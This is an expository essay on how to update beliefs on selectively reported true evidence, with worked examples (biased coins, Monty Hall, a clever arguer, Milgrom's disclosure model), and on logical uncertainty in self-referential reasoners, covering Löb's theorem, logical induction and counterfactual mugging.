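# Filtered evidence and belief updating in self-referential reasoners

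## Selected truths, conditional probability and the limits of computation

Filtered evidence is true information that reached an agent because some process, called the filter, selected it from a larger stock. The selection may be deliberate, as in advertising, or unintended, as when a telescope registers only the brighter stars. *Filtered Evidence*, a topic page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this work first appeared, defines the term more narrowly as evidence chosen because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. How an agent should revise its beliefs on receiving filtered evidence is mostly a question for ordinary probability theory, but it also involves mathematical logic when the selected truths are theorems and the agent may hold beliefs about its own reasoning.

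A used-car seller tells a buyer that the tyres are new and that the car has had one owner. Both statements are true, and each is somewhat more likely to be true of a sound car than a bad one. A buyer who considers only these two facts will become more confident that the car is sound. But the seller knows perhaps forty things about the car, and would have found two favourable ones to mention even if the gearbox were failing. The buyer would have heard much the same pitch either way, so it gives little reason to think the car is sound.

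### The fact and the report of the fact

An agent's *prior* is the probability it gives a hypothesis before new information arrives. The *conditional probability* of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B): of all the probability the agent gives to B, the share in which A holds as well. To *condition* on B, or make a Bayesian update on it, is to adopt P(A | B) as the new probability of A on learning B. The arithmetic is often easier in *odds*, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. Bayes's rule then takes a single multiplication:

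posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), applied this to a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with the two possibilities equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky argued that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

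Zack Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) calculates how a listener should update when either of two speakers reports that flips four, six and nine of ten were heads. The first speaker always reports those three flips, whatever they show. Each head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads, so the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, the odds go from 1:1 to 8:1, and the probability that the coin favours heads is about 0.89. The second speaker reports every head and no tails, so the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds, which end at 8:128, or 1:16, a probability of about 0.06.

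The car seller is more like a speaker who, whenever the ten flips contain at least three heads, reports three of them at random and says nothing about the other flips. Ten flips contain three or more heads with probability 0.997 if the coin favours heads, and 0.70 if it favours tails. The report therefore moves the odds only to about 1.4:1, a probability of 0.59 that the coin favours heads.

Let X be the fact that flips four, six and nine came up heads, and let claims-X be the event that the speaker states X. If the speaker never lies, claims-X implies X. X does not imply claims-X, because the speaker may talk about other flips or say nothing. P(favours heads | X) is 0.89 regardless of the speaker, but P(favours heads | claims-X) is 0.89, 0.59 or 0.06 depending on the speaker. The listener should condition on claims-X, because that is what the listener observed.

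The rule is older than these essays. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, a paper in a philosophical dispute about probability puzzles, credits it to Glenn Shafer's 1985 work. In Shafer's terms, a protocol fixes which propositions a person might learn, and the person should update on having learned this particular proposition out of those possibilities.

Davis warns that a Bayesian listener who is wrong about the speaker's rule can be off by the full difference between 0.89 and 0.06. The selection never misleads a listener who knows the rule, so the whole difficulty is in modelling the speaker correctly.

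### Uncertainty about what already follows

That model can take a lot of computation to use. To find the probability of claims-X under some hypothesis, the listener has to work out what the speaker would state if the hypothesis were true. For Davis's two speakers, this takes a line of arithmetic. If the speaker searches a large body of facts or mathematics for the most persuasive item, the listener has to carry out, or at least predict, a long computation.

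Textbook probability theory ignores the limits of computation. The Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* explains that the theory typically assumes logical omniscience, or perfect knowledge of logic, because evaluating the probability of evidence given a hypothesis requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. Under this assumption, someone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem, including theorems that no one will ever have time to prove.

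*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about statements that logic or arithmetic already makes true or false, but whose truth the agent has not worked out. The Alignment Forum's example is whether the googolth digit of pi is odd, a googol being 1 followed by a hundred zeros. The answer is fixed, but 0.5 seems the right probability. In *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes that a reasoner who has noticed that pi's digits seem evenly spread should assign a probability of roughly 10% to that digit being a 7.

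A finite reasoner cannot know all the consequences of its beliefs, most obviously because it lacks the time. There are infinitely many consequences, and some short statements have only enormous proofs. A faster machine would help with any particular statement but would not remove the problem, and explaining why requires some logic.

### Theorems, anti-theorems and algorithms

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a set of axioms for the whole numbers. They cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include a principle of induction, which says that if a property holds of zero, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of every number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes PA as the standard system of its kind.

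A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A machine can check whether a given list is a proof. "PA proves x" means that some proof ends in x, which makes x a *theorem*. If PA proves not-x, then x is an *anti-theorem*. All the work discussed here assumes that PA is consistent. It follows that no sentence is both a theorem and an anti-theorem and, by Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, that some sentences are neither.

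A set is *computable* if some algorithm always halts and correctly answers whether any given item belongs to it. A set is *computably enumerable* if some algorithm can list its members one after another, perhaps without end. The theorems of PA are computably enumerable because an algorithm can go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, test whether each is a proof, and print the last line of each one that is. An algorithm can list the anti-theorems separately in the same way. But if a sentence has not yet appeared on either list, there is no general way to tell whether it ever will.

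No algorithm that halts on every sentence can answer yes to all theorems of PA and no to all anti-theorems, even if it can give either answer on sentences that PA leaves undecided. *Theory Recursive_Inseparability*, a computer-checked treatment of the subject, traces the idea to J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 work and the name "recursively inseparable" to Raymond Smullyan.

Scott Aaronson's *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* contains a short argument that applies directly here. Suppose the separating algorithm existed and were given sentences of the form "program M halts and accepts".

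1. If M does accept, PA proves the sentence, since the proof can write out M's finite run step by step. If M halts and rejects, PA refutes the sentence in the same way. If M runs forever, the separating algorithm still gives some answer.
2. The algorithm would therefore supply a guesser, a routine that always halts and is right about every program that halts.
3. Now write a program Q. Given the text of any program M, Q asks the guesser what M does when fed its own text, and then does the opposite. Q always halts, because the guesser does.
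4. Feed Q its own text. If the guesser predicts that Q accepts, Q rejects; if it predicts that Q rejects, Q accepts. The guesser is wrong about a program that halts, so no such guesser exists, and no separating algorithm either.

This limits beliefs as well as yes-or-no answers. An agent's beliefs are *computable* if some algorithm can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy in finite time. Suppose computable beliefs gave probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every anti-theorem. An algorithm could then separate the two sets by calculating each probability to within a quarter and answering yes when the result exceeded a half, which no algorithm can do, however long it runs. The same argument, with a finer calculation, rules out probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At any moment, a computable reasoner therefore does at best little better than a coin toss on some sentence that PA settles, though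 it can still improve as it finds more proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel showed how to give every sentence and proof a code number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. PA can therefore express facts about its own theorems. The sign □x stands for the arithmetical sentence "x is provable in PA", and ◊x abbreviates ¬□¬x, "not-x is not provable", meaning that x is consistent with PA.

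If PA proves x, then PA also proves □x, because checking a proof is routine arithmetic. The passage back from □x to x is less simple. The sentence □x → x, "if x is provable then x", looks harmless, and it is true for every x, since PA proves only truths about the whole numbers. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. Martin Löb's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, was a more general result:

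If PA proves □x → x, then PA proves x.

Henkin's sentences are therefore all theorems. Löb's theorem also implies that if PA does not prove a sentence x, it does not prove "if x is provable then x" either, so PA cannot establish in general that what it proves is true.

The result follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □x → x, and add not-x to the axioms. The enlarged system then proves that x is not provable in PA. Since x is not provable in PA exactly when PA together with not-x is consistent, the enlarged system proves its own consistency. It must therefore be inconsistent, which means that PA proves x.

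Suppose a reasoner has not yet discovered whether x is a theorem, and its only certainties come from PA. PA supplies no general rule implying that the reasoner would believe x on learning □x, so a reasoner that wants P(x | □x) to equal 1 has to get this from somewhere else. The gap between □x and x resembles the one between claims-X and X, with the existence of a proof in place of a speaker's statement.

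### Reasoners that figure in their own beliefs

The reasoners in this literature are self-referential in that they assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, some of which are about proofs, the reasoner's own search for proofs, or its own probabilities. A computable reasoner is an algorithm, and PA can describe the run of any algorithm. So "this search will reach a proof of x within a million steps" and "tomorrow this algorithm will give x a probability above 0.7" are both statements about numbers, and the reasoner has to give each a probability.

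In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) model such beliefs as market prices. A share in x pays one dollar if x is true, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for x on that day. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no polynomial-time trading strategy that risks a bounded sum can make unlimited profits from those prices. They show that a logical inductor comes to place strong trust in its own reasoning.

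A self-referential reasoner's own proof search also filters its evidence, because it determines which theorems the reasoner sees and when. For example, a search that tries short strings first finds theorems with short proofs early. When the reasoner finds a proof of x today, it learns x, □x, and that its search produced x today when it could have produced something else. Under ordinary probability theory, it should condition on all three, at least if it can do the calculation.

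### How the subject developed

Yudkowsky's essay of September 2007 considered a clever arguer who is hired to sell a box and may make only true statements. The essay did not use formal logic, and research on logical uncertainty developed separately. Scott Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* begins with a post of June 2013. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper in which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty. MIRI later described two properties that its researchers could achieve separately but found difficult to combine. Garrabrant and the same colleagues then set out their market criterion at length in *Logical Induction* (2016). They acknowledged that the algorithm wastes resources and that its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that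 is.

Other work concerns reasoners who see proofs in an order chosen by someone else. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* showed that, for any computable beliefs that respond to proofs in a certain natural way, some order of proofs keeps those beliefs from ever settling. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presented a prior, due to Sam Eisenstat, to which this result does not apply. An illustrated version followed in March 2018.

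Demski brought the two lines together in March 2020 with *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, which argues that a computable reasoner cannot fully believe an honest speaker. Demski admitted that the argument lacked a practical case of failure. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply from November 2023, offered one in which a reader faces two camps of news sources of unknown reliability. A reader persuaded by either camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's not.

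## Updating on the fact that you were shown something

The case for conditioning on claims-X starts from the rule that an agent should use everything it has learned, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the principle of total evidence in 1947. Conditioning on X alone breaks this rule because it leaves out whatever the speaker's choice of X revealed. Bayes's rule does not have to change, but the listener needs probabilities for what the speaker would say in each possible situation, as well as for the situations themselves. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern call the set of situations the naive space, and the set of situations paired with observations the sophisticated space.

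*Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with a fair die. Someone rolls it out of sight and truthfully says that the result is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Conditioning on that fact gives a 3 a probability of 1/4. But suppose the speaker's only other option was to say "3, 4, 5 or 6", and that the speaker tosses a coin to choose when both statements are true. In 6,000 rolls, the speaker will say "1, 2, 3 or 4" about 3,000 times, after all of the roughly 2,000 rolls of 1 or 2 and half of the roughly 2,000 rolls of 3 or 4. About 500 of those 3,000 rolls are threes, so the right probability is 1/6.

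The best argument for the orthodox position is that conditioning on the report, unlike conditioning on the fact, matches the long-run frequencies. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the problem is the same for personal degrees of belief as for observed frequencies, so the argument doesn't depend on a particular philosophy of probability. Some philosophers still doubt that how one learned a fact is always part of the evidence. Stephen Yablo has an alternative, and the orthodox position may lead to a regress in which one must also observe that one observes.

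### Monty Hall

A contestant on a game show picks door 1 of three. One door hides a car, with equal probability for each door, and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. Steve Selvin posed the problem in 1975. It became famous in 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant answered it correctly in her magazine column and received thousands of letters, some from professional mathematicians who insisted that she was wrong.

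Let X be the fact that the car is not behind door 3. Conditioning on X leaves doors 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, which is the answer most people give. But the contestant has observed claims-X, the host's opening of door 3, and its probability depends on how the host behaves. Suppose he always opens a door, never the contestant's and never the one with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, he cannot. If it is behind door 1 he has a choice, and q is the probability that he then opens door 3. So

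P(host opens 3) = (1/3 × q) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = (1 + q)/3

P(car behind 1 | host opens 3) = (q/3) ÷ ((1 + q)/3) = q/(1 + q)

If the host chooses evenly, q = 1/2, and the car is behind door 1 with probability 1/3 and door 2 with probability 2/3, as vos Savant answered. If q = 1, the host opens door 3 whenever he can, and each of the two doors has probability 1/2. If q = 0, he opens door 3 only when he has to, so the car must be behind door 2. Rosenthal's *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (2008) describes this host as so tired that he crawls to the nearest door he may open. Gill's *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (2010) gives the odds in favour of switching as 1 to q. Since q cannot exceed 1, switching is never worse than staying, whatever the host's bias.

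Now suppose the host slips and accidentally knocks open one of the two other doors. It is door 3, and there is a goat behind it. This was as likely to happen with the car behind door 1 as with the car behind door 2, so doors 1 and 2 now each have probability 1/2. The naive answer is right here, even though the contestant has seen the same goat behind the same door as before.

With this second host, who falls, door 1's probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though he doesn't open it. This exposes a mistake in a popular explanation of the puzzle, which says that door 1 stays at 1/3 because the host was never going to open it, so the contestant has learned nothing about it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), Fallis and Lewis found versions of this reasoning in the work of many mathematicians and philosophers. They recommend asking instead how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

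In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky adds a host who opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize. If this host opens a door, the contestant should certainly stay. Depending on the host, the probability that the prize is behind door 1, given the same open door, can therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2, or 1.

### The clever arguer

In the same essay, the clever arguer is trying to sell a box that may or may not hold a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have blue stamps. If there are enough signs to pick from, a buyer who conditions only on the reported facts will end up believing whatever the arguer wants. The remedy, as with Yudkowsky's biased coin, is to condition on the fact that the arguer chose to report them.

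Suppose there are ten signs, and each is present with probability 0.6 if the box holds a diamond and 0.4 if it doesn't, independently of the others. The buyer starts at even odds. The arguer reports every sign that is present and never mentions a missing one. The buyer hears about four signs, and then the arguer stops.

Each sign that is present multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A buyer who counts only the four reported signs gets 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1 for the diamond, a probability of 0.84. But the arguer would have mentioned the other six if they were present, so the buyer can infer that they are absent. Each absence multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The six absences bring the odds down to about 0.44 to 1, a probability of 0.31. This is below one half because four signs is the average for an empty box, while a box with a diamond averages six.

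It also matters whether the arguer has finished. Suppose the arguer lists the favourable signs in random order. Partway through, the buyer knows only that at least as many are present as the arguer has listed so far.

| Signs reported so far | Probability of a diamond, counting only reported signs | Correct probability if the arguer may go on | Correct probability once the arguer has finished |
|---|---|---|---|
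| 2 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The first few signs hardly matter, because almost any box would have that many. Each further sign raises the probability, and learning that the list has ended lowers it.

That drop may look odd, but probability theory requires something like it. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives a name to the rule that the average of an agent's possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal its present probability. For a hypothesis H and an observation E that may or may not occur,

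P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

This is the probability of H, split into the cases where E occurs and where it doesn't. If E would raise the probability of H, the absence of E must lower it. Yudkowsky's example of people who broke this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote about witch trials in 1631. An evil life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were said to hide their true nature.

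A buyer who counts only reported signs makes the same mistake. No report can lower that buyer's probability, which starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.86 when averaged over everything the arguer might say. The buyer could therefore predict being more confident after the sales talk before hearing any of it. A buyer who also considers which signs the arguer left out ends at 0.5 on average. For this buyer, hearing seven or eight signs raises the probability, but hearing only two or three lowers it by as much.

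The rule also holds in the Monty Hall problem. If the host opens door 2 instead of door 3, the probability of door 1 becomes (1 − q)/(2 − q). Weighting the two results by how often he opens each door gives q/3 + (1 − q)/3, which is 1/3 for any q. *Monty Hall problem revisited once more* (2018) describes a version in which the player must decide whether to switch before the host opens anything. Knowing the host's bias doesn't help in that version, and switching wins with probability 2/3.

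Even a clever arguer cannot shift the average belief of a listener who knows how the arguer selects evidence, which is a strong point in favour of the orthodox position. The arguer can make the listener too confident in some cases only by leaving them less confident in others.

### When the plain fact is enough

People condition on plain facts all the time, and often come to no harm. Statisticians have a condition for when this is safe, which Heitjan and Rubin set out in 1991 and called *coarsening at random*. Treat each possible report as a set U of situations, as with "1, 2, 3 or 4". The condition is that the chance of receiving the report U is the same in every situation that belongs to U:

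P(report U | w) = P(report U | w′) for all possible situations w and w′ in U

When this holds, the report rules out the situations outside U and multiplies the probability of every situation in U by the same factor, so conditioning on the fact gives the same answer as conditioning on the report.

The usual Monty Hall host cannot meet the condition. Opening door 3 amounts to reporting "door 1 or door 2", which he does with probability q if the car is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2, so the condition requires q = 1. But then he never opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1 and always opens it when the car is behind door 3, so the condition fails for the report "door 1 or door 3". Grünwald and Halpern show that whenever a speaker has two possible reports and sometimes gives each, the condition can hold for both only if the situations consistent with both reports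 have a total probability of 0 or 1.

In their analysis, the only arrangement that guarantees the condition, whatever the probabilities, is one where no two possible reports could both be true. This is why the naive answer of 0.89 was right for the speaker who always reports coin flips four, six and nine. That speaker has eight possible reports, one for each pattern of heads and tails, and exactly one is true.

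Grünwald and Halpern describe another safe procedure, in which a sensor is first chosen at random, independently of the state of the world, and the agent then sees its reading. In effect, the agent learns the answer to a randomly chosen question, whatever that answer is. The falling host fits this description because he opens door 2 or door 3 at random, which shows whether the car is behind that door. The ordinary host instead chooses the question based on its answer, because he avoids the door with the car. The clever arguer does the same when he mentions the blue stamp only if there is one.

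Coarsening at random holds often enough in some kinds of data that assuming it is standard practice. Medical researchers can often assume it when records went missing for reasons unrelated to the patients' health, but not when the sickest patients stopped coming. An agent can't tell from the reports alone whether the condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1997 proof that, for any frequencies of reports, some set of probabilities meets the condition and produces exactly those frequencies. They add that this set may have to assign probability 0 to situations the agent had thought possible. An agent that can never check reports against the truth has to justify the assumption from what it knows about the filter.

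### Silence and full disclosure

The six silences were informative because the buyer knew that the arguer would report every favourable sign. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed how the two parties' incentives can produce this behaviour. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product's quality and may report or conceal any of them. He may be vague, but he cannot lie. His commission grows with the amount the buyer purchases, and the buyer knows this.

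Suppose sellers have products with certified qualities from 1 to 10, all equally common, and buyers at first assume that a product has average quality, 5.5, if its seller hides the certificate. Sellers with a 6 or better will then show their certificates. The remaining qualities, 1 to 5, average 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing theirs too. The average for hidden certificates then falls to 2, so sellers with a 3 show theirs, and then to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 do the same. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to show their certificates, so buyers can infer that any hidden certificate is a 1.

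Milgrom proved the general result that in every sequential equilibrium, the salesman discloses everything that bears on the purchase. Roughly, a sequential equilibrium is one in which each side does as well as it can given the other's behaviour, and the buyer's conclusions from a report agree with the salesman's actual strategy.

The proof uses conservation of expected evidence. Let x be the salesman's data and r(x) the report he makes. He could have revealed x in full, so he chooses r(x) only if it leaves the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as x would. But averaged over all possible data, the estimate after r(x) and the estimate after x both equal the buyer's initial estimate. Since the first is never below the second and their averages are equal, the two must be equal for every x. So the salesman never gains from vagueness. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially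 the same argument.

The result depends on several assumptions. Reports must be truthful, either because a demonstration would expose a lie or because the law forbids lying, and they must be free to make. The buyer must also know which way the salesman wants to push. By contrast, a customer who could prove how much a product is worth to her before the seller names a price has good reason to keep quiet, because the seller would charge her the full amount.

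The most demanding assumption is that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested making the amount of data random and unverifiable, but did not explore that case. In the certificate example, suppose half of the sellers at each quality never had a certificate. If certified sellers with a 4 or below stay silent, the silent group averages about 4.6. A seller with a certified 5 therefore does better by showing it, but one with a certified 4 does better by hiding among the sellers who have nothing to show, so some bad news is never revealed.

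Milgrom also found an equilibrium for buyers with limited attention, who can absorb only k pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. In the ten-sign example, suppose the buyer knows that the arguer has time for only four signs. Hearing four shows that there were at least four to choose from, so the buyer's estimate should be 0.60 instead of 0.31.

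### When the listener does not know the filter

All of these answers assume that the listener knows the filter. A defender of the orthodox position can reply that a listener who doesn't know it can assign a probability to each possible filter and condition on the report as before.

This works well in Monty Hall. If the contestant doesn't know the host's bias, only its average value matters, and a contestant with no reason to think the host favours one door over the other will put that average at 1/2. Door 1 then has probability 1/3 again. The calculation is easy to get wrong, though. Gill recounts that a widely cited 1991 paper contained an error at this step, which nobody noticed until two Wikipedia editors did almost twenty years later.

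Suppose the buyer thinks the clever arguer is equally likely to report every favourable sign or to have time for only four. If the buyer then hears exactly four, the probability that the box contains the diamond is about 0.55. The probability of the time limit also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.81, because an arguer with a limit of four would usually reach it, while one without a limit would stop at four less than a fifth of the time. The buyer learns about both the box and the arguer from the same words, and the result depends heavily on what the buyer initially believed about the arguer.

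Often there is no obvious way to choose those starting beliefs, or even to list the possible filters. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle about Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier who radios her headquarters. Headquarters replies that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular half of it, and then the radio goes dead. To condition on receiving this message, she must assign a probability to receiving it in each place she might be, which means considering everything else headquarters could have said. She almost certainly had no list of possible messages in mind before the call, and could not have known what form the list should take until she heard the reply.

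One alternative, used by van Ommen and colleagues, is to treat updating as a game against an opponent who picks the filter to make the listener's predictions as bad as possible. In the die example, under a common way of scoring predictions, the listener's best strategy after hearing "1, 2, 3 or 4" is to give 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each. In Monty Hall, it is to give the chosen door 1/3 and the other unopened door 2/3. Van Ommen and colleagues concede that real speakers seldom try to be as uninformative as they can, but the method limits the expected loss whatever the speaker's motives. In some other games the answer depends on the scoring rule, so it is not always clear what the listener should believe.

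Gill also prefers a worst-case approach, partly because vos Savant's correspondent asked what to do, not for a probability. A contestant who picks a door at random and then switches wins two times in three, however the host chooses between doors. But this guarantee holds only if the host always opens a losing door. If the host opens one only when the contestant has already picked the car, anyone who accepts the offer to switch always loses. A listener who reasons from the worst case doesn't have to weigh the possible filters, but someone still has to decide which filters are possible.

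A second arguer can help more than either calculation. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on this, because either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. If a rival arguer names every sign that the box lacks, the buyer knows all ten and arrives at 0.31 without inferring anything from silence. Yudkowsky also warns against using suspicion of the filter to dismiss unwelcome arguments. The blue stamp is still evidence, and people who already know the best case for their own side have no reason to think that an opponent is withholding further points that support it.

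The hardest filter to model is an arguer who anticipates the listener's reaction. Suppose the owner of a rival box secretly pays the arguer to pose as this box's advocate, and the arguer mentions only one favourable sign. A buyer who assumes that an advocate reports every favourable sign will infer that the other nine are absent, and drop from 0.5 to about 0.04. A buyer who knows about the trick learns only that there was at least one sign to mention, and stays almost exactly at 0.5. But once buyers stop drawing conclusions from a weak case, the trick no longer works, and rival owners have no reason to try it. What the arguer says depends on how the buyer would interpret it, which depends on what the buyer expects the arguer to say.

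Game theorists deal with this circle by looking for an equilibrium, but there may be several. Milgrom noticed one in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman, knowing this, says nothing useful. He excluded it by requiring the buyer to respond to relevant information. In a model by Harbaugh and To (2005), the listener also has some private information about the speaker. Among speakers with good news, the weakest gain the most from announcing it, so an announcement can make the speaker look bad, and in some equilibria speakers keep good news to themselves. Harbaugh and To tested the model's predictions about everyday modesty by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi.

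A speaker who does not mention a doctorate might not have one, or might feel no need to mention it. Bayes's rule gives the right answer once the listener has a probability for silence in each case. When more than one equilibrium is possible, the rule does not supply those probabilities, so the listener has to get them from knowledge of the speaker, in addition to calculating what the speaker would do.

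## Treating a proof as ordinary evidence

The simplest way to apply the rule for filtered evidence to proofs is to treat each proof as an observation. A reasoner would start with probabilities for mathematical statements and condition on every proof it finds, as a listener conditions on a speaker's report. Standard probability theory leaves such a reasoner nothing to learn from proofs because it assumes logical omniscience, which requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. *Logical Induction* recounts that Ian Hacking in 1967, Demski in 2012 and Paul Christiano in 2014 each relaxed this requirement so that it applies only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. A proof can then change the reasoner's beliefs, but the change may not be a Bayesian update.

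### Two ways to learn a theorem

Garrabrant and Demski ran into this difficulty while designing priors that start from a set of axioms and spread probability over the sentences those axioms leave open. There are two ways to update such a prior on a new sentence x: condition the prior on x, or add x to the axioms and rebuild the prior. The two methods gave different results for Demski's own prior and for every other proposal they considered. They called this the two-update problem.

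Demski's prior draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. A small version shows the problem. Its pool holds five sentences, equally likely on every draw: p, not-p, q, not-q, and "p and q". Drawing continues until the kept sentences settle both p and q.

If p is an axiom, whichever of q, not-q and "p and q" comes up first will settle q. Two of the three make q true, so its probability is 2/3, or 0.67. If p is not an axiom, working through the possible draws gives a probability of 7/15 that p and q are both true and 1/6 that p is true and q is false. Conditioning on p then gives q a probability of 14/19, or 0.74. The second figure is higher because conditioning treats p as evidence about the draws, while making p an axiom does not. If p turned out true, "p and q" is more likely to have come up early, which favours q.

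With finitely many axioms, the prior with axiom x could be defined as the old prior conditioned on x. Demski thought this missed the point, because the same gap reappears when a reasoner calculates its beliefs. A reasoner with limited time can only approximate its prior, and it improves the approximation as it proves more sentences. In every design Garrabrant and Demski examined, the step that incorporated a new proof did not look like conditioning.

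They then tried starting from a prior with no logic built in and conditioning it on all of logic. If a prior over every way of labelling all sentences true or false is computable, the logically consistent labellings have a total probability of zero, and Bayes's rule would require dividing by zero. Fallenstein suggested using machines that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. These machines give consistent labellings a positive probability, but no algorithm can approximate the resulting beliefs. The group also considered machines that can correct earlier labels a limited number of times, but did not work out whether an algorithm could approximate those beliefs after conditioning on logic.

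### The paradox of ignorance

In his 2014 report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, Christiano identified a case in which the gap does harm. MIRI introduced the report as offering a tractable way to assign probabilities to sentences of logic and update them on observations.

Two agents want to know whether every whole number has some property that a routine calculation can check for any single number. Every number has it, but PA cannot prove this. The agents have the same prior and axioms, but one has much more computing power. Each also has a machine that checks any number they choose, taking longer for larger numbers.

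1. The weak agent has not proved any individual cases. When the machine reports that 1 has the property, and then 2, and then 3, the agent conditions on each report and becomes more confident of the generalisation.
2. The strong agent has already proved the first million cases, say, and gives each of them probability 1.
3. Conditioning on something that already has probability 1 changes nothing, so the machine's reports on those million numbers teach the strong agent nothing.
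4. The strong agent can learn only from larger numbers, which the machine takes a long time to check.

Suppose both agents start by giving the generalisation a probability of 0.5. They think that if it is false, each number still has the property with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Twenty favourable reports multiply the weak agent's odds by about 8.2, which raises its probability to 0.89, while the strong agent's probability stays at 0.5.

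This assumes that proving the first million cases did not make the strong agent more confident in the generalisation. If each proof raised its confidence as much as a report would, the strong agent would already be much more confident. Christiano suggested treating proofs this way as one solution. But the two-update problem suggests that this won't happen automatically, because proofs and observations affect the agent's beliefs through different mechanisms.

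Some people doubt that there is a paradox. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* argues that the strong agent is right to be less impressed, because it knows other reasons why the individual cases hold and so needs the generalisation less to explain them. A reply in the discussion accepts this if a single explanation covers the early cases but not the later ones. If every case has its own unrelated explanation, however, the reply argues that we still need to explain why they are all true, so the generalisation should become more probable.

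Another commenter pointed out that the explanations may just be direct calculations for small numbers. If so, they should count as evidence for the generalisation, unless an adversary picked the numbers because they had the property. In that case the strong agent would be right to learn nothing from them, just as a buyer is right to discount a clever arguer's list. Christiano's agents face no such adversary, so this defence doesn't remove the paradox. Gietelink Oldenziel proposes averaging each fact's contribution over every order in which an agent might have learned the facts, so that the actual order makes no difference.

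### Paying up over a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from decision theory, gives a different reason to care how proofs change beliefs. A highly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100.

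*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with a digit of pi. In the version Demski later used, Omega asks for $100 if the millionth binary digit is zero. If the digit is one, Omega rewards agents who would have paid had it been zero. An agent that can't calculate the digit gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 and favours paying. An agent that knows the digit is zero sees no possible reward and refuses. So an agent that keeps proving theorems will eventually reject a policy it once endorsed.

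Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) made the point more precise by asking what such an agent would build. Suppose a program that cannot calculate the digit has to write a successor that can, and keeps whatever the successor wins. The only choice that matters is whether the successor should pay. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 or loses $100, depending on the digit. A program that bets on digits of pi at all should take this bet, so it will write a successor that pays even when faced with a proof that it cannot win.

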